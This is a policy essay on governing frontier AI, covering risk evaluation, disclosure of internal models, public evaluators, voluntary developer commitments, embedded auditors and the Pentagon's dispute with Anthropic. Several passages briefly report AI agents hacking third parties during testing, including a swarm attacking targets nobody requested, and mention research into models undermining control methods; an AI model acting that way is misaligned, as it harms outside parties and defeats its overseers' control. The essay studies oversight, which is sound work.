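An expert on how a model works has no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model would help amateurs make a pathogen. It can give one group of amateurs the model and another only the internet, then compare how they do on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. From the results, specialists estimate that the model raises an amateur's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. If 100 people try each year, the yearly chance of a successful attempt rises from about 0.1% to about 1%. If each success would kill a million people on average, the model adds about 9,000 expected deaths a year. The specialists also expect the model to speed up medical research enough to save 10,000 lives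 a year.

These made-up numbers concern technical questions, on which a virologist's opinion is worth more than a voter's. On a simple count, releasing the model saves 1,000 lives a year. But a reasonable person could reject a steady gain in medicine that comes with an extra 0.9% chance each year of a million deaths. Someone else could object that the patients who benefit and the people who die may live in different countries. Knowing biology or how the model works doesn't settle either disagreement.

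Nuclear regulators have separated the question of how much risk a plant poses from the question of how much risk is acceptable. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's existing risk of accidental death. Engineers can estimate whether a plant meets that goal, but knowing how to build reactors does not give them the right to set it.

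Testing also involves value judgements, as the philosopher Richard Rudner argued about science in general in 1953. If three of 20 amateurs succeed with the model and one of 20 succeeds without it, the difference could easily be luck. Treating the model as safe risks an attack, while treating it as dangerous risks withholding something useful, so how much evidence to demand depends on which mistake is worse. A public authority can set that standard without designing the experiment, for example by requiring tests large enough to rule out a doubling of the amateurs' success rate.

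American officials have already tried a similar division of labour for chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a 600-question test that the company Scale AI built with the government's AI evaluation centre. The government chose the subject, and experts wrote questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that the information could be dangerous. Whether 67% is too high is a policy question, and Scale's head of policy said the government has to make such decisions. Scale and the centre worked under a joint research agreement, which shows that a government can draw on expertise it lacks. But its partner may have interests of its own. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought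 49% of Scale in 2025.

### Models that only the developer uses

Governments know less than developers partly because the law lets developers keep what they know to themselves. The gap is widest for models that a company uses only internally. Customers, researchers, rivals and journalists soon find out what a released model can do, but they don't see a model that stays inside the company.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, write that companies often give their own staff "helpful-only" versions of their models, which try to comply with any request, and may let a model change the company's code or start training other models. They add that internal models help build the next generation, and so affect what the public will later use. Keeping a model inside the company does not always protect outsiders. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face were being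 tested at the time, and by August 2026 systems from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked third parties during tests, according to Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*.

Some laws already require developers to report on internal use. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of the risks every quarter. Kwon and Casper find several weaknesses in these laws:

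- The summaries need not include the underlying test data, and officials have no independent way to check them.
- Developers must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word.
- A company can retrain a model every day, so a quarterly summary may describe a model that has since changed a great deal.

The European Union's rules have a similar gap. A developer must give regulators a detailed report on a model when it puts the model on the market, but for a model it keeps in-house, it mainly has to supply a general description of its safety procedures.

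Officials may also need information before they have the authority to ask for it. A federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let them demand a developer's code, training data and trained model. But they would first have to know that the developer had a model the bill covers, and they might not find out about an unreleased model unless an employee told them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would reduce this problem by applying the law to a whole company once its spending on AI research or computing passed a certain amount. Officials could then ask about the company's models without already knowing they existed. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that regulation should help policymakers and the public understand the risks, which they call "arguably the chief task, at least for now". On this view, a government's ignorance is a reason to start regulating.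 They wrote in July 2025, almost a year before Amodei concluded that disclosure was no longer enough.

Regulators in other industries also know less than the companies they oversee, so the law makes the companies produce the evidence. Kwon and Casper note that drug makers must give the FDA detailed trial plans and results, and that nuclear inspectors work inside power plants. An AI developer can fairly worry that officials will leak its secrets or let an enemy steal a valuable model, so the law would have to require good security from the government too. But a developer that fights disclosure in court, as xAI has done over its training data, can't fairly cite officials' ignorance as a reason not to regulate it.

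### The American and British evaluators

Disclosure is of little use unless somebody in government can understand it. In the United States that is mainly the job of the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). New York's legislature originally proposed to start regulating a developer when its training budget reached $100 million, ten times that amount.

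The centre has also lost staff. One director lasted days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in. The centre stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politicians soften the centre's findings, while others hope it will bring more money.

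The centre is still working on evaluation methods. In late November it asked for public comment on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives its user (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Developers give the government access to their models voluntarily. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

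Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger. In mid-2026 it listed £66 million in annual funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to the government's supercomputers. DSIT, the ministry that runs it, says it has tested more than 30 advanced models and secured access agreements with the major developers. A package announced before the October budget included £120 million for the institute (Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*).

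With that capacity, the institute can be blunter with ministers than developers might like to be. On 30 November, at the prime minister's request, it published a letter that had briefed him on the growing risks. The institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If the institute is right, the argument from knowledge overstates both developers' knowledge and governments' ignorance.

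Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has a weakness: it has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute lost access even though it was as competent as before, and got it back after 17 days.

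### If public evaluators stay small

A small evaluator is likely to underestimate how dangerous a model is. The British institute warned in July that cheap tests can underestimate a model's hacking abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). An agency that can't afford a thorough test may therefore approve a dangerous model and give the public false confidence in it.

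A legal deadline could make the government's limited capacity a bigger problem. OpenAI's federal blueprint would require the American centre, CAISI, to evaluate models before release, but CAISI could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, concludes that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Without a deadline, however, the same small agency could delay useful models for months. More staff would not immediately solve the problem because, as Khan also notes, there is no agreed way to measure some of the risks the blueprint covers, including loss of control.

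The argument from knowledge therefore has some force while evaluators stay small. It is a good reason not to let a few overworked officials write detailed engineering rules or decide alone whether each model is safe. It is a much weaker objection to duties that officials can enforce with little technical skill, such as registering, reporting a hacking incident within three days, keeping test results and protecting employees who report dangers. It also doesn't justify letting developers decide how many deaths to risk, because that is not a technical question.

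Governments can also choose to learn more. They already have some information that developers lack, such as classified intelligence about people who want to build weapons, and Khan argues that they could acquire the skills and access to evaluate models themselves. They could help pay for this by charging developers fees. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and approval times fell. A yearly fee of $10 million from each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would give the American centre seven times its present budget, though it would then depend on the companies it examines for most of its funding.

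## Whether developers can bind themselves

While public evaluators remain small, much depends on what developers promise voluntarily. In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave a reason to doubt such promises. He argued that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound", because anyone who can bind himself can also release himself.

This objection doesn't apply to most promises, because people make them to someone else. If you promise to lend a friend your car on Saturday, only she can release you from the promise. A developer publishes its safety framework to everybody, so no particular person can refuse to release it, and it usually reserves the right to revise the text. People can still blame the company for dropping a promise without a good reason. But a framework that the company may rewrite is closer to a statement of its current intentions than to an obligation.

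### What makes a commitment credible

Game theorists call a commitment credible when other people have good reason to expect the promisor to keep it, even on a day when it would rather not. For a developer, that takes four things:

- The commitment is public.
- An outsider can check whether the developer is keeping it.
- Breaking it costs the developer more than it gains.
- The developer cannot change it alone.

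A party can benefit from giving up its power to change the terms of an agreement. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how English kings had repeatedly altered the terms of their loans, which made lenders wary. After the revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's agreement to change them. Government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years, partly because of a war with France, but also because people were now willing to lend. A developer that could not quietly drop its safety rules might likewise win the trust of customers and governments more easily.

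A developer could bind itself without a new statute by signing a contract that lets an outsider stop it, which ordinary courts would enforce. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes one such contract. Independent supervisors would work inside each laboratory, paid from a fund that all the participating companies contributed to. They could halt a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and the company could not dismiss them. The weakness is that the parties to a contract can usually agree to change it, and the members of the public at risk would not be parties.

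### Two games

How much a developer gains or loses by binding itself depends on its rivals. Imagine two developers that each choose between careful and hasty work. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the developer's own payoff and the second is its rival's. Higher is better. The first game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival careful | Rival hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
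| Developer hasty | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival is careful, a developer scores 4 by being hasty and 3 by being careful. If its rival is hasty, it scores 1 by being hasty and 0 by being careful. Each developer therefore scores higher by being hasty, whatever its rival does, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 if both were careful.

A fine of 2 on haste makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. Against a careful rival, haste now gives 2 and care still gives 3. Against a hasty one, haste gives −1 and care gives 0. Both developers therefore choose care, and neither pays the fine. But the fine works only if nobody can waive it. A developer that has promised to fine itself can waive the fine. Two developers that have promised to fine each other can agree to cancel the fines, and once both have been hasty, both gain by doing so.

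In this game, a developer that alone binds itself to be careful ends up worse off, because its rival still prefers 4 to 3 and chooses haste, leaving the careful developer with 0. A conditional promise would work better, because if a developer could bind itself to be careful exactly when its rival is, the rival would get 3 for care and only 1 for haste.

Developers release one model after another, and this repetition can have a similar effect. Suppose each of two developers stays careful until the other is hasty, and is hasty in every round after that. One hasty release then raises a developer's payoff by 1 now and lowers it by 2 in every later round. Staying careful is the better choice if the developer values each round at least a third as much as the one before. A company that expects the next model to decide the race may value later rounds less than that.

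The second game, which game theorists call an assurance game, differs in that each developer would rather be careful if its rival is, perhaps because a disaster would ruin them both:

| | Rival careful | Rival hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Developer hasty | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

No fine is necessary in this game. A developer does better by being careful as long as it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. At a 60% chance, for example, care scores 2.4 on average and haste scores 2.2. In the prisoner's dilemma, haste always scores 1 more than care, however likely the rival is to be careful. A binding promise from one company is also enough here, since a rival that believes it will score 4 with care and only 3 with haste. Inspectors who can tell each company what the other is doing could therefore replace a regulator in this game.

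### Which game developers are in

The most often cited evidence fits both games. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". A careful developer with a hasty rival gets 0 in both tables, so it would feel that pressure in either game.

A developer that believes its rivals are being careful slows down with them in the assurance game, but takes advantage of their caution in the prisoner's dilemma. To tell which game developers are in, investigators could look for internal plans from a time when a rival delayed a model for safety reasons. They could also measure how many customers and how much investment go to whoever releases first, and check whether companies lengthen their own tests after receiving reliable news about a rival's tests. Nobody has published a study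 of this kind, and the available history is suggestive at best. OpenAI took more than six months to release GPT-4 after training it, when no rival was close. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving some testers only days.

Companies may also differ in their payoffs. A developer with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma will be hasty whatever its rivals do, and a rival with the payoffs of an assurance game will then choose haste too. One developer of the first kind is therefore enough to undermine an arrangement that relies on trust.

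Both tables include only the developers. Assurance helps developers be as careful as they already want to be. Two companies could assure each other perfectly and settle on a level of care that suits them both, while still exposing other people to more risk than those people would accept.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, including on outside testing, watermarks and model security. Nine more joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani broke the commitments into specific actions and gave each company credit for those it had publicly shown it was taking. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies scored worst on the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make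 up a trained model, from theft. The average for that commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so a zero does not prove that a company left its models unprotected. It may have had good reasons not to describe its security measures. Some of the 16 companies, such as Adobe, were not building frontier models, so the average is a poor guide to the leading developers. But disclosure is the right thing to measure when judging accountability, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a promise if they cannot tell whether the company has kept it.

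The commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies, later 20, promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits in their frameworks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks by the end of 2025, including nearly all the leading American developers.

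Developers found it easier to publish something than to follow through. Elon Musk's xAI met the deadline with a draft and promised a full version within three months, but was about three months late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that the first release had been experimental. No body was responsible for deciding who was right. The promise not to deploy models that exceed certain limits is also weaker than it looks, because each company sets its own limits and can keep the promise by changing them.

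### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which said it would not train or deploy more capable models until it had adequate safeguards for them. In February 2026 it removed that commitment almost entirely, according to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Time magazine reported, Anthropic would delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

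Kaplan's reason is sound if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company that binds itself alone gets the worst result and its rivals carry on regardless. But if they are in an assurance game, the change did harm, because it gave rivals less reason to expect care from the company most closely associated with it. In either case, people who had relied on the 2023 promise learned that it had always depended on what competitors did. Amodei also complained separately that the old list of requirements wasted effort on minor matters.

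Other developers put that condition in writing. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar clause, under which the company would also press the US government to act.

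Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards in response to a hasty rival resemble the conditional promise that makes caution worthwhile in a prisoner's dilemma, but they differ from it in two ways. They let a company match a hasty rival but do not commit it to match a careful one. Each company also judges for itself whether a rival has been hasty, although it can see little of what the rival is doing, so two developers could each relax their safeguards in the sincere belief that the other had done so first. A clause would be harder to abuse if it took effect only when an independent body had found a rival's safeguards inadequate.

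The 2026 policy does give outsiders more to read. Anthropic publishes risk reports, and METR has reviewed several of them. In its review of the section on AI systems that automate research, METR gave its original opinion and an updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along similar lines (METR, 2026). Outsiders can therefore influence what the company publishes about its risks, though the company still decides what to do about them.

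### Boards and trusts

A developer can also try to bind itself through its corporate structure, by giving control to people who do not profit from moving quickly. OpenAI, for example, began as a non-profit. When it added a for-profit company in 2019, the non-profit's board kept control and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

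Two of those three, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, concluded in *AI Firms Mustn’t Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI’s Board* (2024) that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, so governments must regulate. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied that this misread what had happened. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI had found that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

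The reply explains why the board acted but doesn't address what happened next. The same law firm accepted that the directors acted within their authority. They had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but they could not make the removal last because the staff and the largest investor could take the company's value elsewhere. A better objection to Toner and McCauley is that the board explained itself so poorly that employees had nothing to weigh against their loyalty and their shares. If the directors had published evidence of a danger, they might have kept some employees' support. One episode cannot show that every such board would fail, but it shows that a board needs more than its legal powers.

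In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the business. It gave up that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. Under the structure it adopted that October, the non-profit holds about a quarter of the shares and appoints the directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. OpenAI's commitments under this structure are more credible than a safety framework because it made them to the attorneys general, who can go to court to enforce them. Charity law, a public mandate that predates AI by centuries, made them binding. They are still hard to check because the committee's decisions are not public, as Just Security notes.

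The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no shares in the company, so they do not profit from haste, and they have gradually gained the power to choose a majority of its directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a safeguard in case an untested design went wrong, but it also allows the investors whom the trust is supposed to counterbalance to remove it if enough of them agree.

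Meta has gone further than either, though on a smaller matter. Its Oversight Board, which it funds through an independent trust, makes binding decisions on whether particular posts stay up. In one recent case the Board made Meta restore an anti-scam video that the Taiwanese authorities had posted. Meta chose many of the first members, but the Board now recruits its own. The account in Just Security comes from a founding member, who has an interest in praising the Board but admits that its broader recommendations are not binding. Meta kept the power to change the rules, and it went ahead with cutting back content moderation even though the same member publicly opposed the decision.

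Developers can make binding commitments when they want something in return. Anthropic signed contracts for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, according to an estimate that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. Its suppliers can sue if it doesn't pay, and it needs rapid growth to pay them, so it has bound itself far more firmly to speed than to caution.

### The call to slow down

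In September 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories said publicly that AI was advancing too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and in the Hugging Face incident that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

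Dario Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-level access so that they could check safety practices and report incidents. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law hindered such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and called on governments to require its competitors to do the same. Altman promised the same access at OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but left the details open.

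The order of the steps suits an assurance game, in which each developer will hold back if it knows its rivals will too. Evaluators come first because no developer can rely on a rival's restraint without seeing it. But Amodei also wanted governments to compel the other developers, which would be unnecessary if seeing rivals hold back were enough. He seems to have also allowed for the possibility that some developers wouldn't hold back even then.

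The White House accord followed on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". It makes one useful addition to the 2023 commitments, a request for an external auditor, but a company that breaks it faces no penalty except embarrassment.

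Anthropic was the first to deliver. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic kept the right to remove certain sensitive findings from what they published.

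Anthropic used that right extensively. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up research at the company. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Earlier that year, in February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let METR examine their most capable internal models, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* mentions few important omissions.

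METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the gaps were. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this with Amodei's appeal. He could fairly answer that he had promised to admit evaluators immediately but to slow down only together with others. Without METR, the public would have had to rely on the company's own account of its pace.

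*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read METR's findings alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She could say so publicly, but the arrangement is limited because only Anthropic can decide whether it has crossed the threshold and what follows if it has.

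OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It involves Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods that developers use to control them. Their access is limited to agreed areas, but Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they may publicly explain those limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

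Researchers told NPR that this fell far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the pilot did not meet the pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise of 12 September. OpenAI calls the programme a first phase, so it may grow, but for now nobody outside the company can require it to provide the access Altman promised.

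None of these evaluators can stop a developer from doing anything. Amodei compared them to the officials who work inside banks, but Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that bank supervision depends on three features that his plan lacks. The supervisor does not rely on the bank for pay, can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. A developer that ignores one of these evaluators risks a critical report, but may be able to remove the evidence from it.

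### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other dangerous industries have tried to govern themselves for much longer. American chemical companies adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association required its members to adopt the programme's codes on pollution and safety, but at first no outsider checked whether they complied, and the association did not expel those that did not.

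Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared the toxic emissions that members and non-members had to report under American law, covering about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. Dirtier companies had also been more likely to join, which suggests that some of them used membership to avoid scrutiny.

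However, Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated in 2013 that the same programme had cut industrial accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. A plausible explanation for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that is right, AI developers' voluntary rules should work better against failures that hurt the developer, such as the theft of a model, than against harms to other people.

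The nuclear operators have the better record of self-regulation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams of experienced engineers inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO shows the grades to all the chief executives in private, which puts poor performers under pressure from their peers, and the industry's insurer uses the grades in setting premiums. Safety improved greatly over the following decade, but federal rules also became stricter, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects.

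*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains that INPO succeeded because every operator believed one more serious accident anywhere could close the whole industry. Utilities also had local monopolies at the time, so a careful company did not lose customers to a hasty one. Each therefore had good reason to be careful if the others were. A strong federal regulator also backed INPO. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect when, in 1987, the regulator learned that operators were sleeping in the control room and shut the plant. INPO's pressure helped force out the owner's leaders only after the shutdown.

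Frontier developers share some of these conditions. There are only a few of them, and a catastrophe caused by one could bring severe restrictions on all. But they compete for the same customers, and no American agency yet has the power to shut down a developer the way the nuclear regulator can close a plant. An AI version of INPO would therefore lack much of what made the original effective.

### How voluntary rules become binding

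However, many binding rules began as voluntary ones. Before the United States had a central bank, the banks of New York supervised one another through their clearing house. When rumours spread about a member, the clearing house examined it, published the findings, and suspended or expelled it if it failed. Statutory supervision later replaced this arrangement. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that supervision starts with a contract but needs a law to last.

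AI safety frameworks have already moved from voluntary practice to law. Anthropic created its framework in 2023, other developers copied the idea, the Seoul signatories promised to adopt it, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and follow one. Legislators could see what such a document looked like before they made it compulsory. Embedded evaluators may also become a legal requirement, and the pilots are already showing what a law would need to settle, such as who may remove evidence from a report and who pays the evaluators. The accord allows for later legislation. Voluntary measures can therefore inform later laws, which is a strong reason to welcome them, even for people who think such measures can never be enough.

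Voluntary measures can also delay a law, and companies sometimes adopt them for that purpose. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found that companies cut their toxic emissions faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, and where stricter laws were therefore a more serious threat. If developers respond the same way, Trump's preference for self-policing weakens the accord he signed, because the companies have less reason to keep their promises when the president has told them he does not want to replace those promises with rules.

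## The danger that government misuses a mandate

In September 2026 the administration praised AI companies for policing themselves, but it had already coerced Anthropic twice that year without any AI statute. In February it tried to cut the company off from the whole federal government, and in June it made the company withdraw two models. An opponent of a mandate can therefore accept that voluntary promises are weak and still prefer them, because a government can use a power meant to protect the public for its own ends.

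### Laws and orders

The term "public mandate" covers both general laws and orders to a single company. A legislature can pass a law that makes every large developer test its models for biological risks, and publish it long before it takes effect. An official can also send one developer a letter telling it to withdraw a model by that evening. Neither needs the developer's consent, but the law gives the developer time to read it, argue about it and prepare for it.

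The legal philosopher Lon Fuller explained the difference in *The Morality of Law* (1964) with a story about a king called Rex, who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Among other mistakes, Rex decides each case as it comes, keeps his rules secret and punishes people under rules he made afterwards. Fuller concluded that rules must be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, and that officials must follow them too. Another philosopher, Joseph Raz, later added independent courts that people can reach without long delays. For an AI developer, these conditions come down to five questions:

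1. Did a legislature authorise the obligation, on grounds it stated in advance?
2. Does the obligation apply to everyone in the same position?
3. Could the developer have known beforehand what it had to do?
4. Must officials give reasons and listen to the developer's answer?
5. Can an independent court overturn the decision soon enough to matter?

An order to a single company can pass this test. A health inspector who closes a restaurant acts against one owner, but a statute lists the grounds for closure, the inspector has to say which of them applies, and the owner can appeal. Regulating AI will need orders to single companies, since somebody has to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous.

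A law can meet Fuller's conditions and still be bad. A legislature could require, in clear and general terms, that every chatbot report its users' political opinions to the police. The conditions restrict only how a government uses its power, so constitutional rights have to restrict the purposes it uses that power for.

### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and kills people without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

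In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar term into every Pentagon contract for AI. On 24 February he met Amodei, called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

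Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But he argued that today's AI is too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that in a few cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". Anthropic also believed that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated, so a promise to use Claude lawfully would not rule them out.

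The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, writing that decisions about how the military fights belong to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to defence. The formal designations came in early March, under two statutes.

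The Pentagon also had a security argument. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the operation was the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the exchange, and Amodei had told officials before the designation that he did not object to that use.

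### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on the same day in March. The two courts considered different statutes and reached opposite results.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and found that the statute did not let Hegseth forbid contractors to deal with the company on unrelated matters. The Pentagon no longer relied on its claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude once it was running on military systems, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Instead, it argued that it distrusted Anthropic, citing the company's criticism in the press. Lin held that this was unconstitutional retaliation for speech, and that the government should have heard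 Anthropic before acting. She also noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. It applied a broader law from 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic cannot change a model the Pentagon is already running, but Katsas answered that the military can't use AI that stays "trapped in amber", and Anthropic trains each new version. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting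 of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

The concern about failure in battle is serious because no commander should have to guess what a supplier has built into a model. But every developer shapes its model through training. If that counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could use the 2018 law to exclude almost any AI company whenever it dislikes a safeguard. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the law as covering only deceptive acts and not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

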